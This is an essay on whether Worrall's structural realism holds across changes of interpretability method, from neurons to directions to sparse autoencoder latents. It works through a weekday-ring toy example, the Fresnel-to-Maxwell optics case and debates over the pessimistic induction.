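# Does structure survive changes of interpretability method? A test of epistemic structural realism about neural networks

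## What does it mean for structure to survive a change of method?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a large table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear rule and passes the result to the next layer. The numbers in the tables are the network's *weights*, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. The list that a layer produces for a given input is its *activation*, a vector that can have thousands of entries and that changes with every input. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of these numbers, but it is hard to tell from them which ones matter when a language model completes "the day after Monday is", or what they stand for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability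 Needs Philosophy*, characterise it as the search for the causal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, as opposed to explanations based only on correlations between inputs and outputs.

### Units and features

To explain a network, a researcher first has to divide it into parts. A method's basic part is its *unit*. The obvious candidate is the single neuron, which is one entry of the activation vector. Some methods instead use a direction, a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Others use a *latent*, one learned element of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is a model trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input, also have latents. The newest candidate is the parameter component, a piece of the network's weights.

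A unit is part of the network, or of a tool that a researcher has attached to it. A *feature* is the property of the input that researchers take the unit to represent, such as a curve in a picture or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. The literature uses "feature" for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things the word has meant (neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements and components of circuits) and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the word in yet another way, for the entries of an activation vector in an imagined larger network where every feature has its own neuron. Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction that philosophers of mind have long used, between the *vehicle* of a representation (the internal item that carries information,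 here the unit) and its *content* (what the information is about, here the feature).

The distinction between a vehicle and its content matters because either can change without the other. If a latent that responds to curves replaces a neuron that responded to curves, the feature survives the loss of the unit. A unit can also stay while the feature assigned to it changes, because the label was a conjecture. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats every feature description as a hypothesis to test on fresh examples. Units and features also need not match one to one. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

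### What realists and instrumentalists disagree about

Suppose someone trains an SAE on a language model and finds a latent that is active mostly on passages about deception. Realists and instrumentalists can agree that it is active on those passages, and that turning it up makes the model's output more deceptive, if an experiment shows this. They disagree about whether the latent picks out something that the network itself computes with, and would have computed with if nobody had trained the SAE. The realist thinks it does, while the instrumentalist treats the latent as a tool for predicting and steering the model and sees no need to believe anything further. The same dispute exists about brains, where instrumentalists regard neural representations as useful fictions, as *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) sets out. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an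 unsigned web page, raises the instrumentalist's suspicion that the latents may be properties of the dictionary rather than of the model.

Researchers often write as realists. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations and compares them to the cells of an organism. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) finds neurons unsuitable as fundamental units and proposes "atoms" instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the most explicit philosophical defence of realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is therefore well defined.

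On the other side, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, describe mechanistic interpretability as a type of scientific realism that seeks the one true explanatory algorithm, and they do not adopt that realist view. As part of their case, they fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing, and analysed its activations in standard ways. Several of the main axes of variation still correlated significantly with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this with better than trivial accuracy. They think the problem is that incompatible explanations can fit the same behaviour equally well, so the data do not single one out. They conclude that researchers should value explanations for the prediction and control they allow.

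Williams and colleagues reject the idea of one true decomposition for a different reason. They note that biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and argue that interpretability researchers should likewise judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This answer is reasonable when the competing units are nested, as cells are in organs. It helps less when two dictionaries list different parts for the same layer at the same level of detail.

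### The question

That last situation is the troublesome one, because interpretability researchers have changed their basic unit several times. If each method replaced its predecessor's units, then anyone who believed in the units was wrong each time and has some reason to expect to be wrong again. Philosophers of science call this argument the *pessimistic induction*. John Worrall replied, in the case of physics, that the relations in a discarded theory tend to survive even when its entities do not, and that we may believe in the relations. For interpretability, the first question is whether anything an old method found reappears when a new method replaces it, which we can call *retention*. The second is whether what reappears is relational, meaning the distances, angles, neighbourhoods and linear relations among representations rather than the identity of any one unit. If both answers were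 yes, *epistemic structural realism* would follow, the view that we can know how unobservable things are related but not what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* notes that Worrall's claim is only about knowledge, while other philosophers have also made claims about what exists.

### Seven days on a circle

A small example shows how relations could survive a change of method when units do not. Its numbers are invented, but its circular shape is based on real networks. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* points to circular arrangements of day-of-the-week features in such networks and treats them as a sign that the positions of feature vectors hold information that superposition does not account for.

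Suppose the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle of radius 1, spaced 360/7 (about 51.4) degrees apart, with Monday at 0 degrees. Two researchers each fit a dictionary, which is a set of unit vectors ("atoms") that are added together with nonnegative coefficients. Dictionary A has four atoms, at 20, 110, 200 and 290 degrees, and dictionary B has seven, one for each day.

| Day | Angle | In dictionary A | In dictionary B |
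|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 0.940 of the 20° atom + 0.342 of the 290° atom | 1 of the Monday atom |
| Tuesday | 51.4° | 0.853 of the 20° atom + 0.521 of the 110° atom | 1 of the Tuesday atom |
| Wednesday | 102.9° | 0.124 of the 20° atom + 0.992 of the 110° atom | 1 of the Wednesday atom |
| Thursday | 154.3° | 0.716 of the 110° atom + 0.698 of the 200° atom | 1 of the Thursday atom |
| Friday | 205.7° | 0.995 of the 200° atom + 0.100 of the 290° atom | 1 of the Friday atom |
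| Saturday | 257.1° | 0.543 of the 200° atom + 0.840 of the 290° atom | 1 of the Saturday atom |
| Sunday | 308.6° | 0.948 of the 290° atom + 0.318 of the 20° atom | 1 of the Sunday atom |

Both dictionaries rebuild every point exactly (up to the rounding in the table), but they have no atom in common. A researcher cataloguing dictionary B would list seven units and name them after the days, while one cataloguing dictionary A would find that the 110-degree atom is active on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, and might well label it "midweek".

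The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and for vectors of length 1 it equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.623 for days one step apart, -0.223 for days two steps apart, and -0.901 for days three steps apart. These values are the same for A and B because both dictionaries rebuild the same seven points. They are enough to recover the cyclic order of the week, because each day's two neighbours are the two days with which it has an inner product of 0.623. A researcher who moved from dictionary A to dictionary B would have to give up a belief in "midweek" but could still believe that the days form an evenly spaced ring.

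The relations in the example hold among the rebuilt points, not among the lists of coefficients, and this distinction will matter for real cases. The coefficient lists for Monday and Tuesday have an inner product of 0.802 in dictionary A and 0 in dictionary B, so anyone who looked for the ring in the coefficients would wrongly conclude that it had not survived.

A researcher who matched atoms by angle alone would report close agreement between A and B, because a plane leaves little room for directions to differ and every atom of A lies within 20 degrees of some atom of B. The units nevertheless differ in which days activate them. A small angle is much better evidence of a match in a space of thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular.

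Finally, the ring does not determine which day is which, because moving every label forward by one day leaves all the inner products unchanged. Someone who knows only the relations knows that seven things form a ring, but needs another source to learn that one of them is Monday.

A real SAE may well spread a single shape over many latents, as dictionary A spreads the ring over its atoms. *Can SAEs capture neural geometry*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that no single latent captures a whole curved shape but that a group of latents together can reconstruct it.

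### A new run, a new method, a new network

A researcher's list of units can change because the researcher reran the same method, switched to a different method, or studied a different network. It is easy to mistake evidence about one of these changes for evidence about another.

Rerunning a method on the same network with a new random starting point tests how reliable the method is. The evidence for SAEs is discouraging. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose titled "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features". A latent that did turn up in every run would have passed a real but limited test, because a method can make the same error every time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that recurrence does not show that the latent means what its label claims.

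Applying a new method to the same network is the case that resembles theory change in physics, because the weights, like the world, stay the same while the account of their parts changes. It is more interesting than a rerun because methods make different assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each SAE imposes assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, and that these affect which concepts it can detect. A result that recurs under the same assumptions may therefore be a product of them, and this explanation is weaker if the result also recurs under different ones. It remains possible, because two methods can differ in most respects and still share the assumption that produced the result. Using a larger dictionary or a different SAE design falls somewhere between a rerun and a new method, though the Hindupur result suggests that even a change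 of design can be substantial.

Comparisons between networks have attracted most of the philosophical attention. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which says that networks trained on different data and for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their web page for the paper lists a paper by Hilary Putnam on scientific realism among earlier works with similar arguments. The evidence for the hypothesis is relational. Researchers compute how similar each network's activations are for every pair of inputs, then check whether pairs that are similar in one network are similar in the other. This is called *kernel alignment*. But this applies one method to two networks, whereas theory change involves two ways of describing the same object. Convergence between networks doesn't imply agreement between methods, or vice versa. Two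 networks could share a geometry while rival methods disagreed about the parts of each, and rival methods could agree about a network whose geometry was unique to it.

The objections to the hypothesis are still useful, because they apply to relational evidence in general. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that we cannot tell from alignment what an internal state represents. They draw on a problem from Jerry Fodor. If a state normally occurs when a dog is in view, but also occurs when a horse is seen in bad light, correlation alone does not determine whether it represents dogs or dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. Finding the same geometry in another network does not determine this either. The relabelled week illustrates the same problem. *Reality and Practice* accepts the convergence and the kernel formalism but points out that the formalism is entirely relational,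 so the Platonic reading is an addition to it. A structural realist about interpretability should accept both points, since structural realism claims knowledge only of relations.

### Has anyone made the argument?

Philosophers and interpretability researchers have started to read one another's work, but the structural-realist argument from changes of method does not seem to have been published. Williams and colleagues draw on the philosophical literature on mechanisms and mental representation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the literature on explanation. *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, a newsletter post by elsiejang1, applies Thomas Kuhn's account of paradigm change to the researcher Lee Sharkey's proposal that mechanisms should replace features as the basic unit. The post offers an account of why units get replaced but does not address what survives the replacement.

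*Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) is the closest work that discusses structural realism by name, and it cites Worrall and his answer to the pessimistic induction. Culcu sorted five machine-learning papers by their implicit philosophy of structure. Three were classified as structural idealism, the view that structures are human constructs imposed to organise and predict, and none as structural realism. The absence of structural realism is weak evidence, because one person did all the coding and chose the papers partly for being readable without specialist knowledge. All five also date from 2016 to 2020, before anyone was arguing about SAE latents, so they are poor evidence of what people who train SAEs believe. Culcu defines structural realism as a thesis about what exists in nature, which is stronger than Worrall's thesis about what we can know. To test whether networks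 discover real patterns, Culcu suggests looking for convergence across architectures, which compares networks rather than interpretability methods.

The argument examined below is therefore a reconstruction. Its form comes from Worrall, who was writing about physics. Its evidence, the record of discarded units, comes from interpretability researchers, who did not draw his conclusion from it. No one has published the step that joins the two, so neither Worrall nor the researchers should be blamed for its faults.

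## How does Worrall answer the pessimistic induction?

Worrall wanted to do justice to two seemingly incompatible arguments, the pessimistic induction from past mistakes and the *no-miracles argument*, according to which our best scientific theories work so well that they must be roughly true.

### Success without truth

Physicists calculate with things that nobody can see, such as electrons, and their predictions are often extremely accurate. If nothing like an electron existed, this accuracy would be an odd coincidence. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is the only philosophy that "doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and the no-miracles argument takes its name from this remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some realists apply the argument only to theories with *novel* predictive success, meaning theories that correctly predicted something they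 weren't built to explain. The restriction makes sense because a theory may fit facts its inventor already knew only because the inventor adjusted it to fit them.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, replied with a list of twelve theories that worked in their day but whose central terms, as far as we now know, refer to nothing. The list includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of early medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning bodies supposedly gave off), caloric (heat conceived as a fluid) and the ether, an invisible medium whose vibrations physicists took to be light. The ether is the most damaging example. Siméon Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, developed in the early nineteenth century, implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disc. Poisson meant this as an objection, but François Arago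 did the experiment and found the spot.

Laudan assumes, on the realist's behalf, that a theory cannot be even approximately true if the things it is about do not exist. On that assumption, the ether theory was not approximately true, although it had the kind of success that realists explain by approximate truth. Laudan guessed that for every successful theory whose terms refer to something, the history of science contains half a dozen successful theories whose terms do not. He admitted that testing this guess properly would need far more historical work than he had done.

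Realists often answer that only mature sciences count. This excludes the humours but not the ether, which belonged to nineteenth-century physics, and Putnam held that physics is mature if any science is. Psillos, who defends realism, calls Laudan's argument simple but powerful. The induction needs only the further premise that our present theories are no different in kind from those on Laudan's list.

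### Poincaré's relations and Worrall's compromise

Laudan's list leaves open how much of each theory scientists threw away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks whether they abandon theories whole or whether some parts are more likely to survive than others. Henri Poincaré proposed an answer in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902). He describes an onlooker who sees theories fall one after another, "ruins piled upon ruins", and concludes that science is bankrupt. Poincaré thought this scepticism superficial. Physicists had come to prefer James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory to Fresnel's theory of light, but they could still use Fresnel's differential equations and solve them by the same methods. Poincaré insisted that these equations are not just practical recipes but express relations between real things, and that the relations remain true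 when physicists change their minds about what the things are.

His other examples are less tidy, which makes them more informative. Sadi Carnot derived his principle about heat engines from false hypotheses about heat, and physicists dropped his ideas when they learned that heat can turn into work. Rudolf Clausius later went back to Carnot's reasoning, removed what was wrong and obtained the second law of thermodynamics. Poincaré says that Carnot's theory contained both true and inexact relations. Relations can therefore be mistaken too, and someone has to find out which ones deserve belief.

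Poincaré also discusses dispersion, the dependence of light's speed in a material on its colour. Several physicists after Hermann von Helmholtz started from very different assumptions and arrived at the same equations. Poincaré inferred that the true part of their theories was the part they shared. Agreement among rivals is a different kind of evidence from survival through a change of theory, but he drew the same conclusion from both.

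In his 1989 article "Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?", Worrall defended a position he credited to Poincaré. He argued that the change from Fresnel to Maxwell preserved more than a set of correct predictions but less than Fresnel's full account of the mechanism. He called the continuity "one of form or structure, not of content" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This lets him answer both the pessimistic induction and the no-miracles argument. The pessimistic induction casts doubt on beliefs about what light is made of, and Worrall recommends that we not hold such beliefs. Fresnel's theory succeeded because it was right about the structure, so its success was no miracle.

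Laudan had foreseen an option like this and thought little of it. He wrote that "closet positivists" might be content to keep only an old theory's formal mathematical relations, but that a genuine realist must insist on keeping its entities. Worrall keeps only the relations and calls his position realism. Whether it deserves the name depends on whether the surviving relations tell us anything beyond what we can observe. Poincaré is not entirely clear on this point, since he says in his chapter on optics that the only object of mathematical theories is to coordinate the laws that experiment reveals.

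Worrall defends the epistemic version of structural realism, which is a claim only about knowledge. In 1998, James Ladyman distinguished it from an ontic version and argued for the latter, which holds that the world fundamentally consists of structure, or at least that structure is more basic than objects. The argument about retention requires only the epistemic version.

### Light reflected from glass

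The optical case is simple enough to work through. A ray of light in air strikes a flat piece of glass at an angle *i*, measured from the perpendicular to the surface. Some of it bounces off at the same angle, and the rest enters the glass at a smaller angle *t*. For glass with a refractive index of 1.5, sin *i* = 1.5 sin *t*. A light wave vibrates at right angles to its direction of travel, and we can split the vibration into one part that is parallel to the surface (the *s* part) and another that lies in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays (the *p* part). Fresnel's formulas give the amplitude of the reflected wave as a fraction of the amplitude of the incoming wave:

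rₛ = −sin(*i* − *t*) / sin(*i* + *t*)

rₚ = tan(*i* − *t*) / tan(*i* + *t*)

If *i* is 30 degrees, then sin *t* = 0.5/1.5 = 0.333 and *t* is 19.47 degrees. The difference of the angles is 10.53 degrees and their sum is 49.47 degrees, which gives:

| Part of the vibration | Calculation | Reflected amplitude | Reflected intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | −0.1827 / 0.7601 | −0.240 | 5.8% |
| *p* | 0.1859 / 1.1697 | 0.159 | 2.5% |

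The intensity is the square of the amplitude. A negative amplitude means the reflection turns the wave upside down, though for the *p* part the sign depends on which direction one counts as positive. Unpolarised light contains equal amounts of both parts, so the glass reflects about 4.2% of it.

Fresnel thought these amplitudes measured the motion of the ether. According to Darrigol's *Poincaré's Light* (2012), he believed that the ether was a regular lattice of point-like molecules that act on one another through central forces. To obtain the formula for the *s* part, he assumed that the ether moves by the same amount on both sides of the surface and that the waves carry away as much energy as they bring. He also assumed that the ether is equally stiff in air and glass but denser in glass, by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25. Let the incoming amplitude be 1, the reflected amplitude *r* and the transmitted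 amplitude *τ*. The assumption about motion gives

1 + *r* = *τ*

and the assumption about energy gives

cos *i* (1 − *r*²) = 1.5 cos *t* × *τ*².

The factor is 1.5 because the energy flow depends on density times speed, and light is slower in glass by a factor of 1.5. Dividing the energy equation by the motion equation leaves

cos *i* (1 − *r*) = 1.5 cos *t* × *τ*.

In Maxwell's theory the amplitudes measure the strength of an electric field, and the calculation doesn't involve an elastic solid. The electric field along the surface must be the same on both sides, which gives 1 + *r* = *τ*. So must the magnetic field along the surface, which gives cos *i* (1 − *r*) = 1.5 cos *t* × *τ*. Fresnel's assumptions lead to the same two equations, so the solution is also the same: *r* = (0.866 − 1.414) / (0.866 + 1.414) = −0.240. The *p* part works out the same way. Fresnel's ether theory and Maxwell's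 field theory therefore both predict 5.8% and 2.5%.

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, explain what it means for an equation to specify a structure. A structure is a set of objects together with relations on it, where a relation is the set of pairs (or longer lists) of objects that stand in it. Their example is Hooke's law, which relates the force a spring exerts to how far it is stretched. The law picks out a set of pairs of numbers, and nothing in that set indicates that one number is a force and the other a length. Likewise, the formula for the *s* part picks out pairs of an angle and an amplitude, including 30 degrees and −0.240. The set is the same whether the amplitude belongs to a moving medium or to an electric field.

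### Five conditions

Neither Worrall nor Poincaré lists the conditions a case must meet for this reasoning to apply, so the following list is a reconstruction of what their argument requires.

1. **The old theory succeeded.** If it never worked, there is no success to explain and no reason to think that it got anything right. The bright spot in the disc's shadow is an example of the required kind.
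2. **Scientists gave up its entities.** If they had kept them, the pessimistic induction would have no grip on the case and ordinary realism would do.
3. **Identifiable relations stayed.** Someone must be able to state a particular relation and check that it holds in both theories. It is not enough that some relation or other survived, since, as M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928, any collection with enough members can have a given abstract structure.
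4. **Those relations produced the success.** Otherwise the part that survived might have had nothing to do with the theory's good predictions, and those predictions would be no reason to believe in it.
5. **Their survival was not guaranteed whatever the world was like.** If a relation would have reappeared in the new theory in any case, its reappearance is not evidence that it is true.

Optics easily satisfies the conditions on success and on identifiable relations. It also satisfies the condition on abandoned entities, although the abandonment was gradual. Maxwell's theory made the elastic solid unnecessary, but Poincaré was still asking in 1902 whether the ether exists. As Laudan describes it, the ether's existence was denied only with the special theory of relativity.

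The condition that the relations produced the success also seems to be met. The derivation above uses the matching of amplitudes at the surface and the balance of energy. It doesn't use the lattice of molecules, though it does use the ether's density. In Maxwell's theory an electrical property of the glass takes over the density's role, so one could argue that even this assumption survived in part.

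Survival counts as evidence for Worrall only if it was not guaranteed. Anyone can measure how much light a piece of glass reflects, and physicists would have rejected a new theory that gave 10% instead of 5.8%. The percentages were bound to reappear in any acceptable successor, so their reappearance shows only that Fresnel's predictions were correct, which an instrumentalist already believes. Worrall needs something more to have survived, and the pair of equations connecting the amplitudes on the two sides of the surface did. Maxwell's equations came mainly from the study of electricity and magnetism. Nobody designed them to reproduce what Fresnel had assumed about a vibrating solid, and it is impressive that they did. In the invented example of the seven weekdays, by contrast, survival was guaranteed, because two dictionaries that both rebuild the same points would have agreed on whatever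 shape the days formed.

Scientists' habits could also explain why structure is retained. Stemeroff (2022) points out that retained structure has to reflect a sense in which both theories represent the same reality, because otherwise one could dismiss it as what Psillos calls "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Niels Bohr, for instance, made it a rule that quantum models should reduce mathematically to classical ones for large systems. If physicists accept only theories that contain the old equations, the survival of those equations is not surprising. Laudan doubted that scientists generally follow such a rule, and noted that, as far as he knew, nobody had criticised the wave theory of light for failing to preserve the mechanisms of the earlier particle theory. Even where scientists do follow the rule, it does not guarantee that the new theory will make correct new predictions.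 Retention that results from the rule is therefore weak evidence by itself, but it becomes stronger if the new theory also succeeds in cases where the old one had not been tested.

Poincaré noticed a similar problem with the conservation of energy. The principle is so general that, whatever physicists discover, they know in advance that they will find something constant to call energy. He denied that this makes it an empty truth. He thought that if physicists can no longer use the principle to predict new phenomena correctly, they have extended it too far and the relation it asserts is no longer real.

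### Most equations do not survive intact

Fresnel's formulas survived unchanged, but old equations are usually only approximately right under the new theory, and only within a certain range. Newton took a body's momentum to be its mass times its velocity. In special relativity, this is multiplied by a factor that depends on the body's speed. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, the factor differs from 1 by five parts in a billion. At half the speed of light, it is about 1.15.

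Structural realists reply that this is still retention. The old relation is a *limiting case* of the new one, meaning that the new equation approaches the old one as some quantity, here the speed, becomes small. Explanations can survive as well as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that physicists still accept Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth, even though they have replaced his theory of gravity. The encyclopedia also describes a case without equations. Chemists who believed in phlogiston classed burning, breathing and calcination (the conversion of metals to powder) as one kind of process, and the smelting of ore as its reverse. Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory drops phlogiston but keeps this classification.

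Laudan would not have accepted the reply. On his definition, an old theory is a limiting case of a new one only if the new theory assigns a value to every variable of the old one, and relativity assigns no value to the density of the ether. This is a good objection to the claim that the whole theory survives, but Worrall claims only that some of its relations do. A more serious difficulty for Worrall is that approximate survival is a matter of degree. Almost any two smooth curves that cross agree closely near the crossing point. A structural realist should therefore say in advance how close the agreement must be and over what range, and should prefer cases where the range covers the old theory's successes.

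### Can we separate structure from nature?

Psillos, whose reply to Laudan the encyclopedia calls the most detailed and influential, thinks that Worrall's distinction between a thing's structure and its nature doesn't hold. In his view, describing a thing's nature means describing its properties and how it behaves towards other things. Once we know that light carries energy, vibrates at right angles to its path, travels at a certain speed and exerts forces on charges, it is hard to see what we still don't know about its nature. And if equations describe the natures of things, then the survival of equations supports more than structural realism.

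Psillos accordingly credits the old theory with some correct content. He argues that Fresnel needed the ether for his successful theorising, and that "ether" already referred to what we now call the electromagnetic field. This has some plausibility, since both fill all of space and explain optical phenomena. But Fresnel's ether was a solid, and the field is not a material substance. Worrall answers that what the word refers to does not matter, because two theories can use a term for the same thing and still disagree completely about what that thing is like. Laudan made a related complaint about theories on which a word refers to whatever caused the phenomena that led people to introduce it. On such theories a word could hardly fail to refer, and Aristotle's discussion of falling stones could count as being about curved spacetime.

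Frigg and Votsis's definition lets the structural realist clearly separate the set of pairs that an equation picks out from the interpretation of the numbers, but the surviving structure is then very thin. If Worrall adds more to it, such as the claim that the related quantities are transverse and carry energy, he moves towards Psillos's position. Saatsi (2005) studied the same change from Fresnel to Maxwell and recommends belief in "success-fuelling multiply realised properties", meaning properties that helped the theory to succeed and that quite different things can have. A quantity that stays the same across the surface of the glass would be a natural candidate, since Fresnel attributed it to the ether's motion, while in Maxwell's theory it belongs to the field. All these proposals require someone to pick out the good parts of an old theory. Stanford (2003) objects that we do this with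 hindsight and thinks that the proposals win only "Pyrrhic victories".

### Is the induction a statistical mistake?

Peter Lewis, and separately P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender, regard the pessimistic induction as a fallacy about probabilities. They argue that we can learn little from Laudan's list unless we know how common true theories were. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that scientists in one period proposed 1,020 theories, of which 20 were approximately true. All 20 succeeded, and so did 120 (12%) of the 1,000 false ones. There were then six successful false theories for every successful true one, as in Laudan's estimate. Now suppose that in a later period half of 1,000 theories are approximately true, and that true and false theories succeed at the same rates as before. Then 500 true theories and 60 false ones succeed, so a successful theory has an 89% chance of being approximately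 true. Success is an equally good sign of truth in both periods, and we cannot tell from the first period's long list of failures which kind of period we live in.

The objection also damages the no-miracles argument, which infers probable truth from success. That inference depends on how many theories are true to begin with, which nobody knows. If both arguments fail, Worrall has nothing to reconcile. Magnus and Callender conclude that philosophers should give up "wholesale" arguments about science in general and make "retail" arguments about particular theories.

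The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that some arguments from theory change do not depend on probabilities. If even one mature theory made successful novel predictions although its central entities did not exist, then such success does not require those entities to exist and needs another explanation. Worrall's explanation is that the theory had the right structure. This version of his argument depends on the details of the particular case, not on how many theories of each kind there have been, and the five conditions above can all be checked for a single change of theory.

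## How has the unit of analysis changed, and why?

Interpretability researchers have used five kinds of unit, which gives four changes to test against Worrall's conditions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) is the best guide to the first four units. It gathers the views of researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and many other groups. Its first author, Lee Sharkey, helped invent the fifth unit, so its criticisms of the other four may not be impartial.

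### Neurons

Neurons are part of the network, so researchers don't have to train anything extra to obtain them. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to it, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. To find out what a neuron stood for, researchers collected the inputs that activated it most, or ran an optimiser to construct an input *x* that made its activation *a*(*x*) as large as possible.

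Explaining a network neuron by neuron assumes that the network's coordinate axes mean something. Sharkey and colleagues compare this to the Neuron Doctrine in neuroscience, which holds that the single neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. The approach had successes. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cars. Its main inputs were neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights favoured windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. This explanation of one unit's behaviour by its connections to others is called a *circuit*, and a reader can check it against the weights.

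The same network contained a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Other groups had been finding such polysemantic neurons since about 2015, and neuroscientists had found similar ones in brains. These neurons make circuits hard to interpret, because we can't tell from a strong weight leaving a cat-and-car neuron whether the next layer is using the cats or the cars. Using larger parts of the architecture as the unit didn't solve the problem, since Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text, are polysemantic too. Geoffrey Hinton had argued in 1981 that a network could spread its representations over many neurons, so the idea that neurons might be the wrong unit wasn't new.

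### Directions

A direction is a vector *v* of length 1, and its activation on an input is the inner product *v* · *x*, where *x* is now the layer's activation vector. A neuron is the special case in which *v* has a single non-zero entry. Researchers who moved from neurons to directions therefore gave up only the belief that neurons are a better unit of analysis than other directions. They did not have to deny that neurons exist, whereas physicists eventually denied that the ether exists.

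Two common methods of finding directions optimise different quantities. *Principal component analysis* chooses the *v* for which *v* · *x* varies most across a set of inputs, then repeatedly does the same among directions at right angles to all those already chosen. A *probe* is fitted to labelled examples, such as sentences marked true or false, using the *v* and constant *b* for which *v* · *x* + *b* best predicts the label.

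The reason to expect either to work is the *linear representation hypothesis*. Sharkey and colleagues state it as the claim that a network represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, and represents the intensity of a concept by the length of its vector. In the weak version, this holds for some concepts, and in the strong version, for all of them. They count the success of probes as evidence for the weak version, along with the success of *steering*, in which researchers add a vector to the activations to change what the model does. They also report that researchers have shown the strong version to be false of some models. An older formulation required each feature to occupy only one dimension, but researchers dropped this requirement after they found counterexamples such as a ring of weekdays, which needs two dimensions.

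Researchers could use directions to explain computations that no single neuron carries out. In 2023, for example, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) that could add numbers modulo a fixed number, the way a clock adds hours. They found that it had learned on its own to turn each number into angles and combine the angles with trigonometric identities.

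Superposition, the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons, would also make good directions hard to find, because it packs in more features than there are dimensions. For example, suppose a plane contains five feature directions, at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Neighbouring directions have an inner product of 0.309, and all other pairs have −0.809. Suppose also that the network reads a feature by taking the inner product with its direction, subtracting 0.309 and replacing a negative result with zero. If one feature is present at strength 1, its reading is 0.691 and the other four are 0, so the network can store five features in two dimensions without confusing them.

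Now suppose that the features at 0 and 144 degrees are present together. Each reads 0, because the other cancels it, and the absent feature at 72 degrees reads 0.309. The arrangement works only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and so rarely occurs with a feature that cancels it. It also works better in more dimensions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have an inner product of only about 0.04, so a great many features can coexist with little interference.

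If networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, principal component analysis must miss most of them, because it returns at most one direction per dimension. Probes have no such limit, but they find only concepts that someone thought to label. They also detect correlations, so a successful probe does not show that the network uses the direction it found. Researchers needed a method that could find more directions than dimensions without using labels.

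### Sparse autoencoders

Sparsity is what makes such a method possible. If only a few features are present on any input, one can search for a long list of directions such that a few of them add up to each activation. A sparse autoencoder does this with two layers. The encoder turns an activation *x* into a long list of mostly zero numbers *z*₁, …, *z*ₙ, where *n* is usually much larger than the number of dimensions:

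*z*ᵢ = ReLU(*e*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)

The decoder multiplies each number by a learned vector *d*ᵢ and adds up the results:

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + … + *z*ₙ*d*ₙ

In the basic version, training makes this quantity small, on average over many activations:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty. λ sets the trade-off between error and the number of active latents. The decoder vectors have fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening them and shrinking the *z*ᵢ. Some later versions drop the penalty and keep only the largest values of *z*ᵢ, setting the rest to zero.

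A realist about the latents believes the network has a definite list of features, each with its own direction, and that the dictionary approximates this list. The method's main success was that many latents were far easier to describe than neurons. Sharkey and colleagues mention one latent that was more accurate than the official labels on a standard language task. Researchers also scaled the method up to 16 million latents for a single layer of GPT-4.

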